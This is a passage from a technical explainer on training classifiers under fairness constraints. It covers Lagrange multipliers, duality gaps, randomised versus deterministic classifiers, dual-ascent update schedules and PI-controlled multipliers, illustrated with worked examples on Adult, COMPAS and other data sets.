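A mixture of every classifier trained along the way could contain thousands of models. Cotter and colleagues prove that $m + 1$ models are enough for $m$ constraints, and they give a practical way to find them. Save $T$ models during training and measure each one's loss $f_t$ and violations $v_{i,t}$. Then choose the probabilities $p_t$ by solving

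$$\min_p \sum_t p_t f_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t p_t v_{i,t} \le 0 \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_t p_t = 1, \qquad p_t \ge 0$$

This is a linear program, so some corner of the allowed region is optimal. A corner in $T$ dimensions needs $T$ conditions to hold with equality. One is that the probabilities add up to 1, and the fairness constraints supply at most $m$ more. The rest must have the form $p_t = 0$, which leaves at most $m + 1$ models in use. The two-model example has one constraint, and its solution uses two models.

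Cotter and colleagues tried this on the Adult data set, the census income task introduced at the start. They trained linear models under four limits, one each for women, men, Black people and white people. Each limit required the classifier to identify actual high earners in that group at no less than 95% of the overall rate. They saved 100 models during training, and the linear program kept three. With the plain Lagrangian, test error fell from 16.3% for an equal mix of all 100 models to 15.5% for the three. The equal mix includes models from early in training, so some improvement is unsurprising. In a second experiment, on digit recognition with four kinds of image corruption, the program kept only one model, so the resulting classifier was deterministic.

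The linear program can only choose among the saved models. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary gradient training of a non-convex model does not guarantee that any combination of them will be good, although one can check the measured rates afterwards.

### More than two classes

Work from 2026 extends these methods to decisions with several possible outcomes, such as bands of exam results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, prove that the duality gap is zero when the search covers all randomised classifiers that don't see the group label. They also derive what the best one looks like. For demographic parity, it gives each class $i$ the score

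$$P(Y = i \mid x) + \sum_a \lambda_{i,a}\left(1 - \frac{P(A = a \mid x)}{P(A = a)}\right)$$

and picks the class with the highest score. The multipliers here can have either sign. If a record makes membership of group $a$ likelier than that group's share of the population, a positive $\lambda_{i,a}$ lowers the score of class $i$. The optimal classifier randomises only when several classes tie for the highest score. When ties are rare, as they are with finely graded scores, it makes almost every decision deterministically.

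*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends Agarwal and colleagues' game to several classes and to several fairness definitions at once. The distance from the solution still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The paper reports fairness improvements of up to 92% across ten data sets.

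Their combined constraint imposes both demographic parity and equalized odds, which conflict when base rates differ. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their own guarantees become vacuous when the definitions contradict each other. A developer who wants both would have to allow a large tolerance on at least one.

### Objections to deciding by lot

Elenter and colleagues object that a randomised classifier requires storing a growing number of models and makes decisions harder to explain. The storage problem is mostly solved, since two or three models are no great burden. The difficulty of explaining decisions is more serious. In the two-model example, error rates of 10% and 20% mean that the models disagree about at least 10% of people and possibly as many as 30%, and for these people the outcome depends on the draw. Someone refused credit could truthfully be told that another draw might have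 led to approval, and could reasonably ask to try again.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) collects several objections to randomising as a way of equalising error rates. One is that the people whose decisions are randomised are picked by bad luck and are not necessarily the uncertain cases. Zhang and colleagues' result partly answers this objection, because their optimal classifier randomises only between tied classes. A mixture of a few trained networks can also randomise when there is no tie, since two networks can confidently classify the same person differently.

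Another objection is that randomising the decisions of the better-served group makes that group worse off without helping the other. This is true compared with the unconstrained classifier, but that classifier isn't available if the fairness limit is binding policy. In the two-model example, the alternative to the lottery is model 2, which makes more mistakes overall. The objection is therefore more to the fairness limit than to the lottery.

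Turning the mixture into a deterministic classifier is harder than it sounds:

- Cotter and colleagues suggest weighted voting as a heuristic. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, model 2 wins every vote, so the error goes back to 0.20.
- Zhang and colleagues fix the multiplier at its average and train once more. At λ = 1/3 this could return either model, including the one with a 30-point gap.
- Agarwal and colleagues train a classifier at each of many multipliers and pick one with an acceptable balance. On test data, this came very close to their randomised classifiers. But with four groups, the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they consider too costly.

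A procedure by Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan assigns predictions deterministically in a way that nearly preserves the overall rates. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) notes that similar people then typically get very different predictions. Each person now gets the same prediction every time, but the reason for it is as arbitrary as before.

### Why a flexible network may not need a lottery

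Two models that output probabilities can be combined more naturally by averaging their outputs. If a single classifier outputs one third of model 1's probability plus two thirds of model 2's, its soft gap, the difference between the groups' average probabilities, is the same weighted average of the two models' soft gaps. Its cross-entropy loss is no higher than the weighted average of their losses, because cross-entropy is convex in the probability. So if a family of functions contains all weighted averages of its members, and some member's soft gap is strictly within the limit, the duality gap is zero without any randomness.

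The networks of one fixed size don't form such a family, but a large network can come close to any member of one. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, turn this into a bound. Suppose some network comes within $\nu$ of every function in the ideal family, and changing the predictions by some amount changes the loss and the constraint by at most $M$ times that amount. Let $p(\varepsilon)$ be the lowest loss in the ideal family at tolerance $\varepsilon$. The argument has three steps:

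1. Searching only among networks can't lower the minimum of the Lagrangian. The network's dual value is therefore at least the ideal dual value, which is $p(\varepsilon)$.
2. Take the ideal solution for the tighter tolerance $\varepsilon - M\nu$. A network within $\nu$ of it still meets the original tolerance, and its loss is at most $M\nu$ higher. The best loss for a network is therefore at most $p(\varepsilon - M\nu) + M\nu$.
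3. By the price inequality from the previous section, $p(\varepsilon - M\nu) \le p(\varepsilon) + \tilde\lambda M\nu$, where $\tilde\lambda$ is the best multiplier at the tighter tolerance.

Subtracting the lower bound from the upper one gives

$$\text{duality gap} \le (1 + \tilde\lambda)\,M\nu$$

With several constraints, $\tilde\lambda$ becomes the sum of their multipliers. A richer network shrinks $\nu$ and therefore the bound. The bound is larger when meeting a limit substantially increases the objective.

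The bound is hard to use for any particular network. The slope of $-\log p$ is $-1/p$, so if the probabilities can be as low as 0.01, $M$ is 100. With $\nu = 0.01$ and a multiplier of 0.3, the duality gap could then be as large as 1.3, whereas a network that outputs 0.5 for everybody has a loss of 0.69. Chamon and Ribeiro concede that the multipliers in the bound are hard to evaluate and that standard estimates of them are often too loose to be informative. The bound is still useful as a reason to expect that more flexible networks should have smaller duality gaps.

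*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) proves that the gap is exactly zero for certain kernel methods. These methods build functions from similarities between records and can approximate a very wide range of functions. The result applies to the whole population, not to a finite sample.

Chamon and Ribeiro's fairness experiment used a small network on the Adult data. Without a constraint, reversing a person's recorded gender changed the prediction for about 8% of the test set. With a separate constraint on each record, it changed the prediction for under 1%. This is an easy test, as they acknowledge, because hiding the gender column would achieve the same. It also doesn't measure group fairness, since a network that ignores recorded gender can still approve far more men than women.

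### Whether the trained network meets the limit

A small duality gap means that the dual problem's value is close to the original's, but it doesn't show that the trained network satisfies the fairness constraint. If model 1's error rises from 0.10 to 0.199 and everything else stays the same, the models tie at a multiplier of about 0.0033 and the duality gap shrinks to about 0.0003. Yet training can still return model 1, which violates the constraint by 20 points. *Everywhere Learning* has this limitation in the non-convex case, because its guarantee covers at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian but not necessarily the one that training finds.

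Elenter and colleagues prove a stronger result, which covers every minimiser at the best multiplier. The main idea is that ties between very different models become impossible when the network is rich enough. At a fixed multiplier, the ideal family has a single best function, because the loss is strongly convex in the predictions, meaning that it curves upwards at some minimum rate $\mu$. The best network's Lagrangian is at most $M\nu(1+\lambda)$ above that function's. Strong convexity then limits how far apart their predictions can be:

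$$\text{distance} \le \sqrt{\frac{2M\nu(1+\lambda)}{\mu}}$$

The constraint values can differ by at most $M$ times this distance. Elenter and colleagues add another term because the network's best multiplier isn't quite the ideal one. Because of the square root, halving the bound on the violation requires cutting the approximation error $\nu$ to a quarter, which makes compliance harder to ensure than a good loss.

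This result needs more assumptions than the bound on the duality gap, and a two-sided parity limit doesn't satisfy them as stated. They require some function that does strictly better than the Lagrangian's minimisers on every constraint. If the constraints are $g \le \varepsilon$ and $-g \le \varepsilon$, no such function exists, because lowering $g$ raises $-g$. Using the absolute value $|g|$ instead violates the assumption that the constraints are smooth, because $|g|$ has a kink at zero. A one-sided limit avoids both problems and could suit a developer who already knows which group has the higher rate. Elenter and colleagues suggest that other conditions might replace one of their assumptions, but leave that to future work.

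They tested the theory on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using a two-layer network and limits on how much its predictions could change when gender or race changed. After accuracy had settled, the network broke at least one limit on 85% of iterations, so stopping at an arbitrary moment would usually give a network that breaks one. But the violations were small. The final network was about as accurate as a randomised mixture of the networks from training, and it met the limits about as well. That would be good enough for many purposes, though a developer facing a hard legal limit would want to train with a slightly stricter tolerance.

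The violations also shrank as the model became more flexible, which the theory predicts, and they did so by up to a factor of ten. Elenter and colleagues varied the flexibility by compressing the input data to fewer dimensions, which also removes information about the defendants, so some of the effect may come from the lost information. Like Chamon and Ribeiro's experiment, this one limited sensitivity to recorded attributes, so it is only indirect evidence about parity between groups.

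### Requiring exact equality

The bound on the duality gap relied on tightening the limit slightly, so that a network close to the ideal function would still satisfy the original limit. Exact parity can't be tightened, and a network near a function with exactly zero gap between groups will usually have a small gap of its own.

*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) extends the theory to this case. It assumes a family of functions that contains every splice of its members, where a splice is a function that follows one member on some records and another on the rest. A splice could use model 1 for a fixed third of people instead of drawing it at random a third of the time, with that third chosen so that the error and the gap stay the same. If no single record has positive probability, a theorem of Lyapunov's guarantees that a suitable division exists. The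 ideal problem then has no duality gap, even when the loss isn't convex.

Replacing the ideal family with a network adds a term to the bound. This term depends on how far the weights of a nearly fair network might have to move to make it exactly fair. That distance can be large if small changes in the target require very different weights, and it is hard to compute for a real network.

The theory also requires that, for every combination of small deviations from the targets, some classifier can achieve it. This condition fails if a developer compares every group with the overall rate, as Barthakur and Chamon's formula for parity does, and the groups together cover the whole population. In the table of 300 people, men were 8 points above the overall rate and women 16 points below. With twice as many men as women, women's deviation is always twice the size of men's and in the opposite direction,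 so the two can't vary independently. Dropping one group's constraint fixes this without changing the fairness requirement.

On COMPAS, Barthakur and Chamon compared exact parity with two-sided limits over ten random splits of the data. Exact parity gave the smallest differences between groups, about the same as a tolerance of 0.0001, and the final multipliers were indistinguishable. With a tolerance of 0.01, the differences were noticeably larger. They take this as a reason to avoid choosing a tolerance. That makes sense if the goal is equality, but we should expect a one-point gap under a policy that permits it.

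They also used equality constraints to set each group's rate of positive predictions directly. A target of 50% for every group gave the same test accuracy as exact parity, while targets of 10% and 90% produced classifiers that made the same prediction for nearly everyone.

These experiments used smooth curves in place of yes-or-no decisions, as the theory's assumptions also require. Barthakur and Chamon's convergence guarantee covers the average value of the Lagrangian, and they warn that recovering a network that meets the constraints can still be difficult. The guarantee also assumes that each round nearly minimises the Lagrangian, but they took only one gradient step per round and found that this could still produce networks that met the constraints and performed well.

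## Updating the network and the multiplier in turn

Maximising the dual function exactly would take a complete training run for every multiplier tried, which is too expensive for a large network. The usual shortcut gives the multiplier and the weights one small step each per batch:

```
set λ = 0; choose step sizes η_λ (multiplier) and η_θ (weights)
repeat:
    draw a batch of S records
    compute its average loss f and its violation v
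    dual step:    λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ · v)
    primal step:  θ ← θ − η_θ · gradient of (f + λ·v)
```

The dual step adds a multiple of the violation to λ because the violation is the Lagrangian's derivative with respect to λ. λ therefore rises while the gap exceeds the tolerance and falls when the gap is below it. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, since a wider gap would then lower the Lagrangian.

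This loop lets the network violate the limit during training. Interior-point methods, a classical alternative, keep every intermediate solution within the limit, but *AL-CoLe* points out that mini-batch updates make this intractable. Outside fairness, *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the simple loop, with a separate step size for each multiplier, to keep a detector of language-model errors consistent across paraphrases.

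### Three rounds on the two-rate problem

In the two-rate problem, with a step size of 0.25 for the rates and 0.5 for λ, the primal step is

$$a \leftarrow a - 0.25\,[2(a-0.6)+\lambda], \qquad b \leftarrow b - 0.25\,[2(b-0.2)-\lambda]$$

The rates start at their most accurate values, so at first the loss does not change them. The violation of 0.3 raises λ to 0.15, which lowers men's rate by 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 and raises women's by the same amount.

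| Round | λ | a | b | Gap | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.563 | 0.238 | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.2625 | 0.516 | 0.284 | 0.231 | 0.131 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.324 | 0.152 | 0.052 |

After three rounds the gap has fallen from 40 points to 15. The multiplier has already passed its best value of 0.3, but it rises for another round because the gap is still too wide.

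Updating λ first is convenient for a network, because one pass through the batch supplies both the violation for the dual step and everything needed for the primal step. A programmer could also compute both updates from the old values and apply them together, but then the rates don't change in the first round. After three rounds of this version, the gap is 0.21, but λ has reached 0.41, so using the old values makes the overshoot worse.

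As long as λ stays above zero, it is a running total of past violations times the step size. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), which trains classifiers to be fair and to withstand deliberately altered inputs, turns this into a bound. Since $\max(0,z) \ge z$, each violation $v_k$ is at most $(\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_k)/\eta_\lambda$. Adding up $K$ rounds cancels everything between the first and last multipliers:

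$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} v_k \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta_\lambda K}$$

In the table, the three violations that went into λ average 0.219, which is exactly 0.328/(0.5 × 3). If λ levels off during a long run, the right side shrinks towards zero, so the average violation can't stay positive.

However, this is an average of signed values, as the paper stresses. A network that alternated between 10 points over the limit and 10 points under it would satisfy the bound even though it broke the limit half the time. The last round isn't necessarily the best one either, because dual ascent doesn't improve steadily, as Barthakur and Chamon note.

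### FNNC, batch by batch

FNNC, by Padala and Gujar, applies the loop to a small feed-forward network. Its two layers have 100 and 50 neurons, 200 and 100, or 500 and 100, depending on the experiment. A final softmax function turns the output into a probability $p_i$ for each person. With $a_i = 1$ for one group and 0 for the other, the demographic parity gap in a batch of $S$ people is

$$c_{DP} = \left|\frac{\sum_i p_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i} - \frac{\sum_i p_i (1-a_i)}{\sum_i (1-a_i)}\right|$$

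The gap is the difference between the groups' average soft predictions. Suppose a batch has three men with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and two women with 0.6 and 0.2. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the gap is 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.05, the violation is 0.15.

The multiplier now sets how strongly the fairness term pushes on each prediction. At λ = 0.3, it pushes each man's probability down with strength 0.3/3 = 0.1 and each woman's up with strength 0.3/2 = 0.15. Suppose the woman at 0.2 is a low earner. Cross-entropy, averaged over five people, pushes her probability down with strength 1/(5 × 0.8) = 0.25. Considering only her own record, the step still lowers her probability, but more slowly than it would without the fairness term. Once λ exceeds 0.5, the fairness term's push is the stronger of the two, and the step raises her probability.

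For equalized odds, FNNC computes a false-positive term and a false-negative term:

$$c_{FP} = \left|\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-y_i)a_i}{\sum_i a_i} - \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-y_i)(1-a_i)}{\sum_i (1-a_i)}\right|$$

$$c_{FN} = \left|\frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)y_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)y_i(1-a_i)}{\sum_i (1-a_i)}\right|$$

The constraint limits either their sum or the larger of the two. Dividing instead by the number of people in the group with the relevant label would give true error rates, but each batch would then need at least one such person. In the earlier table of 300 people, only 20 were high-earning women, so a batch of 500 with the same mix would contain about 33 of them, and a batch of 15 would contain only one.

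FNNC computes the disparate impact ratio from the same two averages, so the violation in the five-person batch is 0.8 − 0.4/0.6, or about 0.13.

The training objective averages the chosen term $c$ over all $B$ batches:

$$L = \frac{1}{SB}\sum_{i=1}^{SB} \ell(p_i, y_i) + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{l=1}^{B} c^{(l)} - \varepsilon\right)$$

At each iteration, Padala and Gujar process one batch and take two gradient steps, one that lowers $L$ by changing the weights and one that raises it by changing λ. They use the batch's gap to estimate the average gap over all batches, with 500 or 1,000 records per batch to keep the estimate reasonable. They train for up to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data), which would allow 300,000 updates of λ with 30,000 records and batches of 500.

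To handle several groups, the method compares each group with everyone else and applies a single multiplier to the sum of the gaps. No gap can be negative, so keeping the sum within ε also keeps each gap within ε. But the same ε becomes stricter as the number of groups grows.

The loss can also be something other than cross-entropy. FNNC's alternative, the Q-mean loss, combines the error rates for the two true labels:

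$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\text{false-negative rate})^2 + (\text{false-positive rate})^2\right]}$$

For the 300 people, these rates are 24% and 16% overall, which gives a loss of 0.20. Unlike accuracy, this loss gives both labels equal weight even when one is rare. This loss is also defined only for a batch, so the training code can treat it like the fairness term.

Padala and Gujar give no starting value, separate step size or cap for λ. This makes their results harder to reproduce, because all three can change the course of training. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the trained network will meet the fairness limit. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) classes FNNC among the methods that can't ensure this because they rely on soft penalties or approximations of the constraint.

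### Counting real decisions in the dual step

FNNC uses soft predictions in both steps, but only the primal step needs a gradient through the network. The dual step needs only the size of the gap, so it could use the gap in actual yes-or-no decisions instead. If every man has a predicted probability of 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the soft gap is 2 points, but a cut-off of 0.5 accepts all the men and none of the women. With a tolerance of 5 points, using the soft gap would lower λ, while using the gap in decisions would raise it.

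*FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) takes the second approach. On every batch, it measures how much better or worse than average the classifier treats each group and adds 0.01 times that amount to the group's multiplier. When the goal is equal error rates, the amount is the overall error rate minus the group's, so it is positive for a group with a below-average error rate. The multipliers can be positive or negative because they enforce equality. If the developer allows a tolerance, each group needs two multipliers.

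The primal step then becomes ordinary training with a weight on each group's errors. If two thirds of a batch are men, as in the table, the weights are

$$w_{\text{men}} = \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\lambda_{\text{men}} + \tfrac{2}{3}\lambda_{\text{women}}, \qquad w_{\text{women}} = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\lambda_{\text{men}} - \tfrac{2}{3}\lambda_{\text{women}}$$

The table's classifier makes errors on 20% of men and 16% of women, or 18.7% overall. The first update therefore lowers the men's multiplier by 0.00013 and raises the women's by 0.00027. This moves about 0.0002 of weight from women's errors to men's, and a thousand similar updates would move about 0.2. The method uses cross-entropy instead of the error counts when it computes the gradient.

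The extra computation is small and doesn't depend on the size of the network, because the predictions are already available. Enforcing exact equality can have a larger drawback. A group's weight can become negative, which makes training increase the group's errors rather than reduce them. Maheshwari and Perrot prove that the fairest accurate model sometimes requires a negative weight. Cross-entropy with a negative weight also has no lower bound, so a weight that stayed negative for long could push the network towards extreme predictions.

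### Once per batch or once per epoch

Fair-Lagrangian Dual, by Tran and colleagues, changes the price less often. During an epoch it updates the weights on every mini-batch while the multipliers stay fixed. At the end of the epoch it measures the violations on the whole training set and updates the multipliers:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda^{\max},\; \lambda_i + s\,|\mu_{\text{all}} - \mu_i|\big)$$

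For demographic parity, $\mu_i$ is the average prediction for group $i$, $\mu_{\text{all}}$ is the average for everyone and $s$ is the step size. In the table, men were 8 points from the overall rate and women 16, so a step size of 1 would add 0.08 to the men's multiplier and 0.16 to the women's. Equalized odds needs two multipliers per group, one for each true label. These multipliers can only rise, up to the cap $\lambda^{\max}$.

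The two-rate problem shows the benefit of waiting an epoch between dual steps. Suppose an epoch has 60 batches. With a step size of 0.25, each primal step halves the distance between the rates and their best values for the current λ, so the rates are almost at those values by the end of the epoch. With one dual step of size 0.5 before each epoch, λ takes the values 0.15, 0.225 and 0.2625 over the first three epochs, and the gap falls to 0.25, 0.175 and 0.1375. λ rises toward 0.3 without passing it.

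But those three epochs take 180 primal steps. Alternating single steps would overshoot but still settle at the right answer within the first 60, when the epoch schedule still has a 25-point gap. Per-epoch updates also need an extra pass through the training data to measure the violation, though this takes less compute than an epoch of training because it requires no gradients. A developer could avoid the pass by averaging the batch violations from the epoch, but most of those were measured with weights that have since changed.

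This comparison makes the per-batch schedule look better than it is, because the two-rate problem has no sampling noise. In real training, a batch gives only an estimate of the violation, which can be far off when the batch contains few members of a group. Measuring the violation on the whole training set avoids this error.

Chamon and Ribeiro also prefer slower dual updates, because their convergence guarantee assumes that training nearly minimises the Lagrangian before each change to the multipliers. They acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds when the two updates simply alternate. In their experiment on the Adult data, they used batches of 128 and updated the multipliers once per epoch for 300 epochs. With 30,000 records, that would mean about 234 primal steps for every dual step. The network may get close to the minimum in that many steps, but this does not establish the guarantee's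 assumption, although they still report good results.

Updating the multiplier once per epoch seems the safer default when a dataset has a few thousand records and one group is small. Per-batch updates make more sense when epochs are long, since a network that trains for only five epochs would otherwise get only five multiplier updates.

The per-batch loop can also run after training. Troxell and colleagues apply it to small batches of new cases that arrive one after another. Their primal step adjusts the network's predictions, leaving the network itself unchanged, to minimise the squared distance from the original predictions plus a penalty on the batch's gap. This problem is convex and has few unknowns, so a solver can minimise it exactly in every round. The multiplier then rises or falls with the violation, weighted by batch size. They prove that the weighted average of the batch gaps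 is at or below the tolerance in the long run, although any single batch may exceed it.

Tran and colleagues also give a private version of Fair-Lagrangian Dual, for cases where the trained model must not reveal anyone's group. It limits the length of each person's contribution to the fairness gradient to a constant $C$, then adds random noise in proportion to the most that the gradient could change if one person changed group. They bound this change by $2C\lambda^{\max}/(n_{\min}-1)$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group in the batch. If that group makes up 8% of the data, it has about 40 members in a batch of 500 and about 4 in a batch of 50, so the noise is 13 times as large in the smaller batch. Noise in the dual step is usually much smaller because it depends on the smallest group in the whole training set. Their proof does not account for the fact that when a person changes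 group, the group's size changes too, and with it the divisor in the group's average. The true effect can therefore be almost twice the bound, which makes the privacy protection correspondingly weaker than stated.

### Starting values, step sizes and caps

Fioretto and colleagues start their multipliers at 0, while Chamon and Ribeiro start theirs at 1. With a start at 0, the network first learns to be accurate and then gives up accuracy only as the multiplier rises. If the constraint uses the absolute gap, a multiplier that starts too high can take many rounds to come down, because the violation can't fall below −ε. In the two-rate problem with a tolerance of 0.1 and a dual step size of 0.5, λ falls by at most 0.05 per round, so going from 1 to 0.4 takes at least 12 rounds. If the multiplier can't fall at all, as in Fair-Lagrangian Dual, 0 is the only safe starting value.

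The effect of a dual step size depends on the scale of the violation and the number of updates. Sixty updates of 0.008 per epoch move λ about as far as one update of 0.5. Fioretto and colleagues report a dual step size of 0.0001 over 100 epochs for their fairness experiments. If λ rose once per epoch in proportion to the gap, which can't exceed 1, it could not get above 0.01. Yet on the Adult data their learned multiplier reduced the gap from 0.185 to 0.055, while a fixed weight of 1 reduced it to 0.063. Their code probably measures the violation on another scale, for instance as a sum over records, or updates λ more often. In a different program, a step size of 0.0001 may therefore leave λ too small to have much effect.

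Chamon and Ribeiro update the multipliers using Adam with a step size of 0.01. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so while the violation keeps the same sign, λ moves by roughly 0.01 per epoch whether the network misses the limit by 20 points or by 2. This prevents sudden jumps, but λ is no longer a running total of the violations, so the bound on the average violation doesn't apply.

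Troxell and colleagues instead shrink the step over time, dividing it by $\sqrt{t+1}$ after $t$ updates. Barthakur and Chamon note that suitable shrinking steps make dual ascent converge when each round minimises the Lagrangian exactly. But the multiplier can then barely move in response to a late change, such as a gap that reopens as the network starts to memorise its training data.

A cap on λ is most useful when the network can't meet the limit at all. If the violation stays at 0.05 with a dual step size of 0.5, λ rises by 0.025 per round and reaches 25 after a thousand rounds. By then the loss hardly influences the weights. A cap keeps such a network usable. If λ stays at its cap while the violation remains positive, that is a clear sign that the network can't meet the limit under that cap.

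### A second model for the multipliers

Using one multiplier per constraint works for a few groups but fails for combinations of race, age, sex and other attributes, which can number in the hundreds. If each round samples one constraint, each multiplier rarely changes. In the extreme case of a data stream in which each record has its own constraint, each multiplier gets only one update, and the constraints have almost no effect on training.

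Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, in *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models*, replace the list of multipliers with a second model. Its input is a description $z_i$ of a constraint, such as the make-up of the group, and its output is that constraint's multiplier $\lambda(z_i;\gamma)$. With $v_i$ for the violation of constraint $i$, the Lagrangian becomes

$$L(\theta,\gamma) = f(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda(z_i;\gamma)\,v_i(\theta)$$

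The primal step is unchanged. The dual step now adjusts the second model's weights $\gamma$ to increase $L$, so a violation in one group also raises the multiplier for groups with similar descriptions.

The simplest multiplier model gives all constraints the same multiplier, which enforces only their average. If one group is 10 points over its limit and another is 12 points under, the average violation is −1 point and the multiplier falls, even though the first group is still over its limit. A linear model enforces several weighted averages instead of one. Narasimhan and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because a multiplier model too simple to enforce every constraint still enforces a sensible combination of them.

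They tested the idea on 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high crime rates. Minimum percentages of Black, Hispanic and Asian residents defined 535 overlapping groups of communities, and no group's error rate could exceed the overall rate by more than one point. The classifier was linear throughout. The violations below are 95th percentiles, so 95% of groups did at least this well:

| Multiplier model | Training error | Training violation | Test error | Test violation |
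|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 11% | 5 points | 15% | 9 points |
| One shared multiplier | 14% | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Linear | 14% | 3 | 15% | 14 |
| One hidden layer | 14% | 2 | 16% | 10 |
| Three hidden layers | 20% | −2 | 21% | 5 |

On the training data, the largest model satisfied at least 95% of the constraints but nearly doubled the error rate. It did about as well as an earlier method that searches for the worst-treated group at every step, without that search. The simpler models' violations were also small in training, but they were large on new communities, where the linear model's violations were clearly larger than the unconstrained classifier's. Even the largest model exceeded the limit by 5 points on new communities.

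The approach worked better in a search-ranking task, where every query, including new ones, has its own fairness constraint. Across 100 test queries, it cut the 90th-percentile violation from 0.28 to 0.20, while the ranking error rose from 39.4% to 41.2%. Constraining the average over all queries instead lowered the 90th-percentile violation only to 0.25.

The theory behind these models assumes exact minimisation over the classifier's weights and produces a randomised classifier. In the experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues took ordinary gradient steps for both models. They say that keeping only the final classifier often but not always works well.

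## Overshooting multipliers and ways to steady them

After three rounds of the two-rate problem, λ was above its correct value of 0.3, but the gap was still above its limit of 0.1. The dual step adds up violations, so λ keeps rising until the gap reaches the limit. By then λ is too high, and only negative violations can lower it.

| Round | λ | Gap | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.152 | 0.052 |
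| 4 | **0.354** | 0.099 | −0.001 |
| 5 | 0.353 | 0.073 | −0.027 |
| 6 | 0.340 | 0.067 | −0.033 |
| 8 | 0.309 | 0.081 | −0.019 |
| 10 | 0.295 | 0.098 | −0.002 |
| 12 | 0.295 | 0.103 | 0.003 |

λ peaks at 0.354 in round 4, and the gap goes on falling to 6.7 points in round 6. Later λ drops slightly below 0.3 and the gap creeps back over the limit. These swings shrink by about 30% per round, so the problem does settle. But a developer who stopped at round 6 would have a loss of 0.056 instead of 0.045, having paid for more fairness than the limit requires.

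Some simple fixes have drawbacks:

- **A smaller dual step.** In this problem, any dual step below about 0.17 removes the oscillation. With a step of 0.1, though, the gap takes 30 rounds to settle within a point of the limit, compared with 9 rounds for a step of 0.5, even counting the overshoot. For a network, the threshold is unknown.
- **Resetting λ to zero once the constraint is met.** Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, warn that a noisy estimate can trigger such a reset wrongly. Even without noise, a reset after round 4 would send the gap from 10 points back to 25, because nothing would then oppose the loss.
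- **Momentum.** Momentum repeats part of the previous update, which often speeds up ordinary training. Here it keeps pushing λ up after the violation has started to shrink. Repeating 30% of each update makes λ peak at 0.44 and takes the gap below one point.

### Proportional-integral control

A thermostat that reacts only to the accumulated error has the same problem as the plain dual step. Engineers add a term that reacts to the current error, which gives a proportional-integral (PI) controller. Sohrabi and colleagues build on earlier work that applied such controllers to multipliers in reinforcement learning. For an inequality constraint, their update is

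$$s_t = \nu s_{t-1} + (1-\nu)v_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \kappa_i v_t + \kappa_p (s_t - s_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $v_t$ is the violation and $s_t$ is a running average of it. The integral gain $\kappa_i$ acts as the dual step size. The proportional gain $\kappa_p$ sets how strongly λ reacts to changes in the violation, and ν sets how much those changes are smoothed. With $\kappa_p = 0$, the update is plain ascent.

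With ν = 0 there is no smoothing, and the extra term is $\kappa_p(v_t - v_{t-1})$. When the violation is shrinking, this term is negative and λ rises more slowly. If the violation shrinks fast enough, λ falls even though the network is still over the limit. With equal gains, this happens when the violation falls by more than half in one round.

In the two-rate problem, setting both gains to 0.5 and treating the first change as zero gives:

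| Round | λ | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.281 | 0.156 |
| 6 | 0.295 | 0.119 |
| 8 | 0.299 | 0.106 |

The distance between λ and 0.3 now halves every round, and λ never passes 0.3. The once-per-epoch schedule produced the same values of λ earlier, but it took 60 primal steps per round instead of one. But the gap approaches its limit from above, so stopping early leaves a small violation, whereas plain ascent would have made the gap smaller than required. If the limit is hard, a slightly stricter tolerance during training would help.

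Sohrabi and colleagues also work out when oscillation stops for a problem with one weight and a linear constraint. If the loss has curvature $h$ and the constraint has slope $a$, very small steps converge without oscillating when

$$h + \kappa_p a^2 \;\ge\; 2|a|\sqrt{\kappa_i}$$

Plain ascent relies only on the curvature of the loss, $h$, to settle. If the loss is flat ($h = 0$), it never settles, but a large enough $\kappa_p$ makes up for the missing curvature.

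To check whether the multipliers were right, they trained a linear classifier to separate two species of iris, with one constraint for each of 70 training flowers. This problem has a single correct set of multipliers. Every method that didn't diverge classified all the flowers correctly, but only the PI controller found the correct multipliers, so good accuracy doesn't show that λ has settled.

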